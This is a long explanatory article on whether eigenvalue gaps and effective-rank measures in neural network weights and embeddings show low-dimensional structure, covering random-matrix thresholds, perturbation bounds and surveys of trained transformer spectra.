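# Whether Eigenvalue Gaps in Neural Network Weights or Embeddings Reveal Low-Dimensional Structure

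## What an eigenvalue gap is and what people infer from it

An eigenvalue gap, or spectral gap, is an unusually large drop between two consecutive values in a matrix's spectrum. The spectrum lists, from largest to smallest, how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. Researchers compute spectra from the weights or embeddings of neural networks, especially transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Often a few values are much larger than the rest. People then tend to conclude that the network computes in a small subspace, a few directions out of thousands, and that people could interpret those directions.

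That may well be true of a given network, but each step from an eigenvalue gap to an understanding of the network needs its own evidence.

### The matrices inside a transformer

A vector is a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow. Two numbers specify an arrow on a page, and three specify one in a room. Nobody can picture an arrow specified by four thousand numbers, but its length and its angles with other arrows are defined in the same way. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries, and the weights are the numbers in the matrix. Training a network means adjusting those weights.

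A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector from the token embedding, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Every layer then reads from the tokens' vectors and adds its result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these running vectors the residual stream. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

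The two kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which treat each token separately. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head has a query matrix and a key matrix, whose product determines which other tokens the head attends to, or takes information from. Its value matrix determines what information it takes, and its attention-output matrix writes the result back to the stream. In a feed-forward layer, an up-projection matrix expands the vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on the entries, and a down-projection matrix returns the result to the original size. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, analyse all of these layer matrices in three pretrained models, and most work on weight spectra examines some or all of the same types.

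Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, so anyone looking for meaningful directions needs a method other than reading the vectors' entries. A spectrum offers one, because rotation leaves its values unchanged.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

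For activations, the vectors that a network computes as it processes text, the usual starting point is the covariance matrix. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, build it for feed-forward layers as follows. They run the model on N tokens and record one vector per token, which gives a table X with N rows and D columns. They subtract the average vector μ from every row and compute

Σ = (X − μ)ᵀ(X − μ) / (N − 1)

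where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The result is a D × D table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how far pairs of coordinates rise and fall together.

An eigenvector of a covariance matrix Σ is a direction v that Σ scales without turning: Σv = λv. The eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the data along v. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so that the rows of Σ are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (1.9, 1.9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1). The eigenvalues are therefore 1.9 and 0.1, and the data are spread widely along the diagonal (1, 1) and narrowly across it. Finding these directions and their variances is called principal component analysis, and a plot of the eigenvalues in descending order is called a scree plot.

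Subtracting the average matters because a gap after the first eigenvalue may otherwise reflect only where the cloud of points is located, not its shape. In the text embeddings that *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) analyses, the mean direction dominates the spectrum if it is left in.

Weight matrices are usually not symmetric and often not even square, so they call for the singular value decomposition, which exists for every matrix:

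W = USVᵀ

In W = USVᵀ, the factors act on an input from right to left. Vᵀ gives the input's components along a set of perpendicular directions, the right singular vectors. S multiplies each component by a singular value σ, which is never negative. U maps each result onto its own output direction, a left singular vector, and these directions are also perpendicular. An input of length 1 along the first right singular vector therefore comes out with length σ₁. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW.

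The rank of W is the number of its nonzero singular values. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, rely on a classical theorem that keeping the k largest singular values and setting the rest to zero gives the best rank-k approximation to W. They also explain that rank itself is of little use on real data, because a matrix with real-valued entries almost never has a singular value of exactly zero. Its rank is therefore nearly always as high as it can be, even when most of its singular values are tiny.

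### Measuring the gap and the dimension

One can measure the gap after position k as a difference, λₖ − λₖ₊₁, or as a ratio, λₖ / λₖ₊₁. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change the ratio, so it is the natural choice for comparing layers. The difference limits how far an error in the matrix can tilt the leading subspace (the space spanned by the directions before the gap). *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a standard bound, in which the sine of the tilt angle is at most the size of the error E divided by the gap. The size of the gap also depends on whether one plots singular values or eigenvalues, because a ratio of 3 between singular values of W is a ratio of 9 between the corresponding eigenvalues of WᵀW. Random-matrix theory addresses how large a drop must be before chance stops being a good explanation.

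Another family of measures, called effective rank, estimates how many directions carry most of the spectrum, regardless of where any drop occurs. Thibeault and colleagues list seven versions, of which four account for most of the use in neural network research.

| Measure | Formula | Usual input |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | eigenvalues of a covariance matrix |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | singular values |
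| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | singular values |
| 95% count | smallest k for which the first k values reach 95% of the total | eigenvalues or singular values |

In the formulas (though not in the covariance equation) Σ means "add up over all values".

When n values are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that if one of the n values shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n. The ratio is a softer version of the rank and never exceeds it.

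Roy and Vetterli proposed the entropy-based measure in *The Effective Rank* (2007). It divides each singular value by the sum of them all, takes the entropy of the resulting shares (a measure of how evenly they spread) and exponentiates it. The result lies between 1 and the rank. In their example, two coordinates are strongly correlated, like the cigar above, and the covariance matrix has rank 2 but an effective rank of about 1.2. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based measure on the same input. The two can differ noticeably when the spectrum has a long tail of small values, since entropy gives the tail more weight.

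Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. *MSign* (2026), which proposes a training method built around stable rank, explains that when it is near 1, almost all of that sum comes from the top singular value, and when it is near the full rank, the singular values are roughly uniform. One very large singular value is enough to lower the stable rank, whatever the others look like.

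The 95% count has several versions with similar names. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, add up the unsquared singular values and divide k by the total number of singular values to get what they call the pseudo rank. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counts the dimensions needed to explain a given share of the variance of activations, which means adding up squared singular values.

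### A gap without low dimension, and the reverse

Two example spectra have 100 eigenvalues each. The stepped spectrum is 10, 10 and then 98 ones, and the smooth spectrum is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100. The stepped eigenvalues sum to 118 and their squares to 298, so the participation ratio is 118² / 298, or about 46.7. The smooth eigenvalues sum to about 5.19 and their squares to about 1.635, which gives a ratio of about 16.5. The other measures are also calculated from these numbers, since a covariance matrix's eigenvalues and singular values are equal.

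| | Stepped: 10, 10, then 98 ones | Smooth: 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio between neighbours | 10, after the second value | 2, after the first value |
| Share of the total in the top two | 17% | 29% |
| Participation ratio | 46.7 | 16.5 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Stable rank | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Directions for 95% of the sum | 95 | 78 |
| Directions for 95% of the sum of squares | 86 | 11 |

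An eigenvalue gap and a low effective dimension are different properties. The stepped spectrum has an obvious gap, but its two leading directions account for only a sixth of the total, and the matrix is high-dimensional by most of the measures in the table. The smooth spectrum has no gap and no natural place to cut, since the ratios between neighbouring values fall gradually from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33 and on towards 1. It still has the lower effective dimension on every measure in the table.

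The table also shows that "effective rank" conveys little without a definition. For the smooth spectrum, it ranges from 1.6 to 78 depending on the definition, and squaring the values before counting is enough to reduce 78 to 11.

### The chain of claims

An argument that runs from a spectrum to an understanding of the network contains four claims:

- **There is a gap.** Some drop in the spectrum is larger than one would expect without any structure.
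- **The matrix is nearly low rank.** The leading directions alone reproduce almost all of it.
- **Behaviour depends on the leading subspace.** The network keeps its abilities when only those directions remain, and loses them when those directions go.
- **The directions have meanings that a person can state,** such as "this one tracks whether the text is in French".

None of these follows from the one before it. The stepped spectrum has a gap, but the best rank-2 approximation of its matrix misses a third of the matrix's squared size. Thibeault and colleagues, who study networks from brains to food webs, define their "low-rank hypothesis" as a rapid decrease of the singular values, which doesn't require a gap.

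Inferring a network's behaviour from the matrix is harder. A good low-rank approximation has a small error averaged over all possible input directions, but a network receives particular inputs. A direction with a small singular value can still matter if the inputs along it are large or if later layers amplify the result. Thibeault and colleagues distinguish the low rank of a network's weights from the low dimension of its dynamics and calculate the error in going from one to the other. They warn that researchers who unknowingly assume low rank can end up with an oversimplified model.

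Interpreting individual eigenvectors as meaningful requires a further inference. In the stepped spectrum, the two leading eigenvalues are equal, so the data determine their plane but not which perpendicular axes within it are the eigenvectors. Even when the eigenvalues differ, the method always returns perpendicular directions, whereas a network's features may overlap (researchers call this superposition).

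Published arguments often start partway through this chain of inference. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) pools 500 vision transformers (transformers for images) in one scree plot. The top 16 directions hold most of the variance, which the paper takes to indicate a shared low-dimensional subspace. This is reasonable evidence of low rank, even without a gap, but it doesn't show what the models do with those directions.

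Even when all four claims hold, the cause of the gap remains in question. It may come from the task, the data, the training procedure or the architecture. The architecture clearly limits the query-key product, whose rank cannot exceed the size of the head, often 64 or 128, as Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. A plot of its full spectrum therefore falls to zero after that many values, even in an untrained model. Weight decay, which is part of the training procedure, may also produce a gap. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by the weight times the learning rate times a small constant, usually 0.1 in language models. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that this alone pushes the query-key product towards low rank. If so, a compact spectrum might reflect the training procedure as much as the problem that the network learned to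 solve.

### Why researchers want the chain to hold

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out in detail what a trained network computes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the network's parameters correspond to the binary code. Elhage and colleagues write that this requires breaking models into pieces that humans can interpret. They hope the work will help explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of more powerful models.

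A trustworthy gap would help that programme because a team could inspect twenty directions in each layer but not thousands. Researchers can compute a weight spectrum from the weights alone, without labelled examples or a prior guess about what the network represents. The values are already in order, so researchers know where to start inspecting and, if there is a gap, where to stop.

It is risky to assume that the dimensions beyond the gap are unused. When Elhage and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the token embeddings of large models, the spectrum fell off quickly, and the embeddings occupied a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. They took most of the residual stream's dimensions to be free for other layers to store information in.

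## What statistics says a gap can and cannot show

Statisticians needed rules for judging eigenvalue gaps long before transformers existed. Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying skills, called factors, and the analyst has to choose how many to keep. *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) calls this probably the most important decision in the procedure. Keeping too few factors loses information, and keeping too many produces factors that nobody can interpret.

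### The scree test and parallel analysis

Raymond Cattell proposed the scree test in 1966. The analyst finds the elbow of the scree plot, where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope, and keeps the factors before it. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes the test as a subjective search for a gap. Some plots have several elbows, and rescaling an axis can make a different one stand out.

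The slightly older Kaiser criterion requires no judgement because it keeps every factor whose eigenvalue in the correlation matrix exceeds 1. Each variable in a correlation matrix has variance 1, so a factor with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single variable. The criterion would work if the analyst could measure the whole population. But Braeken and van Assen explain that in a sample, about half of the eigenvalues exceed 1 even when the variables are all unrelated, because chance correlations inflate the leading eigenvalues.

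Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed using random numbers to estimate how much chance contributes. The method, parallel analysis, has three steps:

1. Generate a random table with the same size and variances as the real one, but without correlations between the columns.
2. Compute its eigenvalues, and repeat many times to see how much they vary.
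3. Keep the first real factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue usually is in the random tables. Then compare the second with the second, and so on, and stop at the first failure.

Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average of the corresponding eigenvalues from random data, but analysts now often require it to exceed their 95th percentile. A popular version shuffles each column of the real table separately instead of generating new numbers, so every variable keeps its values but loses its relation to the others.

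Dobriban (*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, 2017) proved that the shuffling version reliably selects the large components in certain factor models but doesn't select the smaller ones. One reason is an effect that Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling scatters the variance of a very large factor without removing it, so the shuffled tables have more variance than the real noise, which raises the threshold for every later factor. Dobriban and Owen therefore subtract each accepted factor before testing for the next.

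*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (Jha, 2026) simulated 2,000 samples of 200 variables with 12 true factors. The top singular values of the shuffled tables rose when one factor had six times the loading of the others, and also when the errors came from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common. To limit the influence of extreme values, Jha replaces every number with its rank within its column before shuffling.

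Sensible rules for choosing the number of factors can disagree on the same data. *semanticfa* (2026) describes software that analyses questionnaires using text embeddings of their items, and compares five rules on one example. Parallel analysis and a network-based rule gave five factors, the Kaiser criterion and a refinement of it gave six, and an entropy-based rule gave two. Looking only for the biggest drop would have given one, because the first eigenvalue, 29.63, was far larger than the rest.

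### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Random-matrix theory can replace Horn's simulations with a formula. Take n samples of p unrelated variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix equals 1, but the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix spread out. In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur worked out how far. Let c = p/n, the ratio of dimensions to samples. As n and p grow with c fixed, the sample eigenvalues fill the interval from a to b, where

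a = (1 − √c)² and b = (1 + √c)²

For c ≤ 1, their density at a value λ inside the interval is

√((λ − a)(b − λ)) / (2πcλ)

If the noise has variance σ² instead of 1, the edges a and b are σ² times as large. When c exceeds 1, there are more dimensions than samples, and the surplus eigenvalues are exactly zero.

The spread arises because principal component analysis fits its directions to the sample. In a thousand dimensions, a few thousand random points always vary unusually widely along some directions by chance, and the method finds those directions.

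The effect is large even with 25 samples per variable, where the eigenvalues of pure noise run from 0.64 to 1.44. With four samples per variable they run from 0.25 to 2.25, and with one, from 0 to 4. The eigenvalues within each range form the bulk, and a value clearly above the upper edge is an outlier.

Noise also lowers the effective rank. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues average 1 and their squares average 1 + c, so the participation ratio of pure noise is p/(1 + c). With 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 samples, the ratio is 800, even though the true variance is the same in all 1,000 directions. The stable rank of a large random square matrix is only about a quarter of its size, because its squared singular values average 1 and the largest is near 4. A claim that a network has low effective rank therefore needs a null model, just as a claim about a gap does.

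Sampling also shrinks real gaps. The stepped spectrum described earlier had true eigenvalues of 10, 10 and then 98 ones. If someone estimated it from 400 samples, the two largest eigenvalues would appear near 10.3 and the rest would spread between 0.25 and 2.25, so the tenfold drop would become a factor of about 4.6.

The law assumes that the entries of the table are independent and have the same finite variance, but they needn't follow a bell curve. The result for the largest eigenvalue also requires a finite fourth moment (the average of the entries' fourth powers), as *Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of heavy-tailed sample covariance matrices with general growth rates* (2016) explains. Under these conditions the edge is sharp even at moderate sizes. Dobriban and Owen quote a formula which implies that, with 4,000 samples and 1,000 dimensions, the largest noise eigenvalue varies by only about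 0.01 around 2.25.

To apply the law to a weight matrix, researchers treat its rows as the samples and its columns as the variables. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns has c = 1/4.

### When a real direction becomes visible

The spiked covariance model, which Johnstone introduced, adds a little structure to the noise. All but a few of the true eigenvalues equal 1, and the exceptions are called spikes. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that a spike of size l produces an outlier only if

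l > 1 + √c

They proved this for complex Gaussian data, and *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* covers real data and other distributions. The threshold is now called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition. Below it, the largest sample eigenvalue sits at the edge of the bulk, where it would be without any spike. Above it, the spike appears at

l(1 + c/(l − 1))

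which is always larger than l. Donoho and Feldman (2022), in *Optimal Eigenvalue Shrinkage in the Semicircle Limit*, also give the accuracy of the estimated direction. The squared cosine of the angle between the true eigenvector and the sample eigenvector tends to

(1 − c/(l − 1)²) / (1 + c/(l − 1))

above the threshold and to zero below it. This number is the share of the estimated direction's squared length that lies along the true one.

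For c = 1/4 the bulk ends at 2.25, and a spike must exceed 1.5 to be visible.

| True eigenvalue l | Where it appears | Squared cosine | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.25, the edge of the bulk | 0 | 90° |
| 1.6 | 2.27 | 0.22 | 62° |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 39° |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.83 | 24° |
| 10 | 10.28 | 0.97 | 10° |

The spike at l = 3 is easy to see, and its estimated direction is mostly right. At l = 1.6 the outlier still reflects a real direction, but 78% of the squared length of the estimate is noise. Anyone who interpreted that eigenvector by the tokens or neurons with large entries would mostly be interpreting chance. Dobriban and Owen note that, in general, detecting a factor takes less signal than estimating its direction usefully.

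Even detection is doubtful at l = 1.6 unless the data set is very large. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (Sakuma and Valeau, 2026) restates a formula for how much an outlier varies from sample to sample. With 4,000 samples and 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.020, while the outlier is only 0.017 from the edge.

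*On the principal components of sample covariance matrices* (Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues, 2015) shows that when an outlier eigenvalue is well separated from the bulk and from other outliers, its eigenvector lies close to a cone around the true direction. The rest of the eigenvector is noise, spread evenly over the directions perpendicular to the true one. This breaks down when two outliers come close together.

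Structure can be present without producing an outlier. A direction with 40% more variance than its surroundings produces none at c = 1/4, although Bloemendal and colleagues found that the eigenvectors near the edge still contain faint information about it. The model also assumes only a handful of spikes. If a network stored thousands of weak features, they would probably change the shape of the bulk rather than produce a few clean outliers.

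For activations, more data helps. With 100,000 samples instead of 4,000, c falls to 0.01 and the threshold to 1.1. The spike at l = 1.6 then appears at 1.63 with a squared cosine of 0.96. Sakuma and Valeau note that the threshold disappears as c approaches zero. But neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations, so 100,000 tokens amount to fewer than 100,000 independent samples, and a threshold based on the token count will be too low. Successive positions in a random walk depend on one another much more strongly, so a few principal components dominate even though the steps are pure noise. For a weight matrix, collecting more samples isn't an option, because the matrix's shape fixes c.

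### What a gap does guarantee

The bound on tilt mentioned earlier comes from the Davis-Kahan theorem of 1970. Unlike the spiked model, the theorem assumes nothing about where errors come from. Let Σ be the true matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let E be the error in the estimate. In the version of Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the true and estimated leading subspaces of dimension d satisfy

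‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2 · min(√d · ‖E‖_op, ‖E‖_F) / (λ_d − λ_{d+1})

Θ contains the d angles between the two subspaces, and the left side is the square root of the sum of their squared sines. ‖E‖_op is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector, and ‖E‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The original theorem has no factor of 2, but it defines the gap using both true and estimated eigenvalues. The newer version uses only the true ones, which makes it easier to apply in theoretical work. Yu and colleagues prove a similar bound for singular vectors, so a bound of this kind also applies to weight matrices.

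A large gap keeps the leading subspace stable. Suppose the first eigenvalue is 3, the second is 1, and the error matrix multiplies the length of any vector by at most 0.1. The sine of the angle between the leading directions with and without the error is then at most 0.1, so the leading direction moves by less than 6°. If the second eigenvalue were 2.8, the bound would be 1, which every angle satisfies.

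For activations, E is the difference between the covariance matrix computed from a sample of text and the one that unlimited text would give. A trained weight matrix has no sampling error, but E could be the change from rounding the weights to fewer bits or training slightly longer.

Yu and colleagues show that the bound cannot be improved much in general. In one of their examples, the leading true eigenvalues are 3 and the others are 1. An error just over half the gap lowers the 3s to slightly below 2 and raises some of the 1s to 2, which makes the estimated leading subspace perpendicular to the true one.

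### Rotation inside the subspace

The guarantee applies to the subspace as a whole. Yu and colleagues state that the estimated eigenvectors come close to the true ones after a suitable rotation within the subspace, but the theorem does not restrict which rotation that is.

A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. Let Σ be a diagonal matrix with entries 3, 3 and 1. Its leading subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, and the gap after it is 2. Consider two possible errors:

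- **An error on the diagonal** adds 0.01 to the first entry and subtracts 0.01 from the second. The eigenvalues become 3.01, 2.99 and 1, and the two leading eigenvectors are the coordinate axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).
- **An error off the diagonal** puts 0.01 in the two entries that link the first two coordinates. The eigenvalues are again 3.01, 2.99 and 1, but the leading eigenvectors now point along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0).

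The two errors are equally small and give the same eigenvalues and the same plane, but the individual directions differ by 45°. They would differ by just as much if the errors were a million times smaller. Software that computes eigenvectors doesn't warn about this. Estimated eigenvalues almost never tie exactly, so the output looks like a definite list of separate components.

Near-ties cause the same trouble. For a single eigenvector, the gap in the bound is the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. If the first two eigenvalues are 3.05 and 3, an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 4 on the sine, which is useless because a sine can't exceed 1. A clear gap after the twentieth eigenvalue therefore supports claims about a 20-dimensional subspace, but a claim about the seventh direction needs gaps on both sides of the seventh eigenvalue. A simple check is to run the analysis separately on two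 halves of the data and compare both the subspaces and the individual directions.

### Moderate gaps

The Davis-Kahan bound allows for the worst possible error, so it is often too loose for random noise. In the spiked model with c = 1/4 and l = 3, the true gap is 2. The noise raises some eigenvalues from 1 to 2.25, so the error is at least 1.25, and the bound on the sine of the angle is also at least 1.25. A sine can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, although the actual angle is only 24°.

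Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a Moderate Gap Condition*, narrow this difference. They calculate that the classical theorem needs a gap of about 157 times the error to guarantee a tilt of at most 1%. Their own result applies once the gap is at least four times the error (and no more than a quarter of λ_p, the last leading eigenvalue). For the leading p eigenvectors and a gap δ = λ_p − λ_{p+1}, they bound the tilt by

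24 · ( (‖E‖/|λ_p|) · log(6σ₁/δ) + r²x/δ )

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of the true matrix. For positive eigenvalues, r is the number of eigenvalues greater than λ_p/2, and x is the most that the error couples any two of their eigenvectors. The full size of the error, ‖E‖, is now divided by the leading eigenvalue, which may be much larger than the gap, and only x is divided by the gap. For a random symmetric n × n error matrix whose entries have variance 1, ‖E‖ is about 2√n, while x is at most of order log n.

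This helps when the leading eigenvalues are far above the noise but not far above their neighbours. The bound falls to 0.1 only when λ_p is hundreds of times the error, because of the factor of 24 and the logarithm. The bound is also effective only if the error is not strongly correlated with the leading eigenvectors. Rounding error in a network's weights probably meets that condition, but the changes from further training may well not, since each update depends on the current weights.

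### Function, meaning and cause

These theorems concern one matrix and the errors in it, not the rest of the network, so they can't show whether the network's behaviour depends on a direction. In an attention head, one can even create a gap without changing the behaviour. Between the value matrix and the attention-output matrix, the head only takes a weighted average over tokens, so one can multiply a row of the value matrix and any matching bias by 100, then cancel the change by dividing the matching column of the attention-output matrix by 100. The value matrix then has a very large first singular value and a large gap after it. The product of the two matrices stays the same, which is a good reason to analyse products where the architecture allows it.

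Even a statistically stable eigenvector may not correspond to a meaningful feature. Suppose activations contain two independent features, each with variance 1, whose directions are 60° apart. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, a threefold drop. The first eigenvector points halfway between the two features, and the second points along their difference. Neither matches a feature, and more data would only make the estimates of these two directions more precise.

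The theorems take the true spectrum as given, so they don't explain what caused a gap. If one true eigenvalue is 3 and the rest are 1, the outlier is the same whether a feature of the data raised one direction or weight decay shrank all the others.

### Why the thresholds are weaker for trained weights

Researchers nevertheless often use the Marchenko-Pastur edge to identify what a network has learned. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) states that eigenvalues outside the law's range "indicate learned structure". *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value of each weight matrix, computes the edge and labels everything above it as signal. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is approximate, because trained weights are not random Gaussian matrices and may have heavy-tailed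 spectra.

When a matrix has heavy-tailed entries, one very large entry can produce an outlier eigenvalue by itself. *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices* (2007) proves that without a finite fourth moment, the largest entries of a matrix determine its top eigenvalues. For symmetric matrices scaled so that the bulk ends at 2, *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices* gives a top eigenvalue of S + 1/S when the largest entry S exceeds 1. A largest entry of 3 therefore produces an outlier at 3.33, even though all the entries are independent. The larger the entry, the more the eigenvector concentrates on the two coordinates that the entry connects, so this kind of outlier does not reflect a pattern across the whole layer.

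Unequal variances can have a similar effect. Take a matrix of independent entries with 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, where one column has variance 3 and the others have variance 1. Its true covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 3 and the rest equal to 1, so the sample covariance matrix has an outlier near 3.375, as it would if there were a shared direction. In a weight matrix, this would mean only that one input coordinate has larger weights than the others. Shuffling the entries within each column would reproduce the outlier and so show that it comes from the unequal variances, whereas shuffling all the entries together would remove it.

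Shuffling all of a matrix's entries helps identify outliers that come from large entries, because it preserves the entries but destroys their arrangement. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) applies this test to networks that show grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training data to solving the task in general. It reports that after very long training, eigenvalues above the edge appear in the shuffled matrices just when test accuracy collapses. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) calls such outliers "correlation traps" and treats them as signs of possible overfitting. In these networks, an outlier that survives shuffling may be a sign of damage rather than useful structure.

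Violations of the independence assumption are harder to correct for. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights of a layer using the same examples and errors, so their final values depend on one another and the Marchenko-Pastur edge is no longer valid. Estimating the noise level from the middle of the spectrum doesn't solve this, because training has changed that part of the spectrum too. An outlier is evidence against the hypothesis that the entries are independent and similarly distributed, but that hypothesis is already known to be false for a trained matrix. A more demanding null model is a second network with the same architecture and training procedure, trained on data without the structure in question. Training would correlate the weights of both networks, so a gap would count as evidence of that structure only if it were clearly larger in the original network.

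## What the weight spectra of trained transformers look like

The first broad surveys of trained weights covered image classifiers and small language networks. They found clean eigenvalue gaps mainly in the older and smaller networks, and later work on transformers has only partly changed that conclusion.

### Martin and Mahoney's phases

Martin and Mahoney (2018; journal version 2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW layer by layer and compared them with the Marchenko-Pastur law. In LeNet5, a small network from the 1990s that recognises handwritten digits, the law fitted the bulk well, and a few outliers lay clearly above the edge. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and in nearly every larger network they examined, they found no satisfactory fit. The eigenvalues thinned out gradually into a heavy tail, with no visible edge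 to the bulk.

They arranged these shapes into five phases of training, plus a sixth for networks that training has constrained too much.

| Phase | Eigenvalues of WᵀW | Clear gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | A Marchenko-Pastur bulk | No |
| Bleeding-out | A few values just past the edge | Barely |
| Bulk-plus-spikes | A bulk, with a few values far above it | Yes |
| Bulk-decay | A bulk whose edge blurs into a tail | Closing |
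| Heavy-tailed | A long tail without an identifiable edge | No |
| Rank collapse | One or a few huge values, and many near zero | Yes |

Apart from rank collapse, a clear gap appears only in the middle of this sequence. Martin and Mahoney expected the weight spectra of large, well-trained networks to become heavy-tailed, with no threshold separating signal from noise. They warned that layers with such spectra may have no good low-rank approximation.

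They also produced the five main phases in a small version of AlexNet by changing only the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update. As they lowered it from 500 to 2, the spectra went from random-like to heavy-tailed and test accuracy rose. Whether this network showed a gap therefore depended on the batch size.

Martin and Mahoney fitted a power law to the tails, in which the density of eigenvalues near λ is proportional to λ^(−α). The kth-largest eigenvalue then falls roughly as k^(−1/(α−1)). An exponent of 2 gives eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the smooth spectrum used as an example earlier. They fitted 24 layers from image classifiers and 82 from language-processing networks, and more than 80% of the exponents lay between 2 and 4. With an exponent of 4, the first eigenvalue is typically only 1.26 times the second, and the ratios between later consecutive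 eigenvalues are smaller.

A gap at the top of a power-law spectrum can still arise by chance. If the eigenvalues were independent draws from a power law with an exponent of 2, the largest would be more than three times the second-largest in a third of all matrices. A single outlier above a heavy tail is therefore weak evidence of a separate component.

### How far to trust the exponent

*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) extended the survey to about 7,500 weight matrices from image classifiers. It reported heavy tails with small exponents in nearly all large pretrained networks, and networks with smaller exponents tended to perform better on new data. If that holds, the exponent can help judge a network without test data.

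A common way to estimate it is the Hill estimator, which uses the k largest eigenvalues:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λₖ₊₁)

The sum runs from i = 1 to k, and the analyst chooses k. The formula returns a number for any spectrum. For the spectrum 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it gives 2.13 with k = 10 and 2.04 with k = 50, both close to the correct value of 2. For the stepped spectrum of 10, 10 and then 98 ones, which isn't a power law, it gives 1.43 with k = 2 and 11.9 with k = 50. An estimate that keeps changing with k suggests that no single exponent describes the tail.

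Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested whether the tails of weight spectra in image classifiers follow a power law. In one layer of VGG19, the estimated tail exponent was roughly twice as large for the largest eigenvalues as for the intermediate ones. They also ran significance tests on eight other weight matrices and could retain the power law in only two. They concluded that the exponent is a heuristic for comparing spectra and not a genuine property of the tail.

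The two groups reached opposite conclusions about AlexNet's second fully connected layer. Martin and Mahoney found that a power law with an exponent of 2.25 fitted better than several other curves, such as the exponential and the log-normal. Thamm and colleagues tested whether the power law fitted acceptably and rejected it. Both results can be right, because the best of several candidates may still fit badly. With 4,096 eigenvalues, a test can also detect deviations too small to matter. Rejecting the power law doesn't establish a gap, since a tail can be smooth without following any simple formula.

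Thamm and colleagues also found that most singular vectors in these networks looked random and that only those with large singular values clearly deviated. This supports looking for learned structure at the top of the spectrum, but it doesn't show that the rest contains none. In one experiment, they trained a network so that its weights barely moved from their random starting values, and the spectrum of its second hidden layer stayed almost exactly Marchenko-Pastur. Yet resetting that layer to its starting weights lowered test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something that its spectrum did not show. They found this structure only by analysing the difference between the trained and starting weights, which contained a low-rank part.

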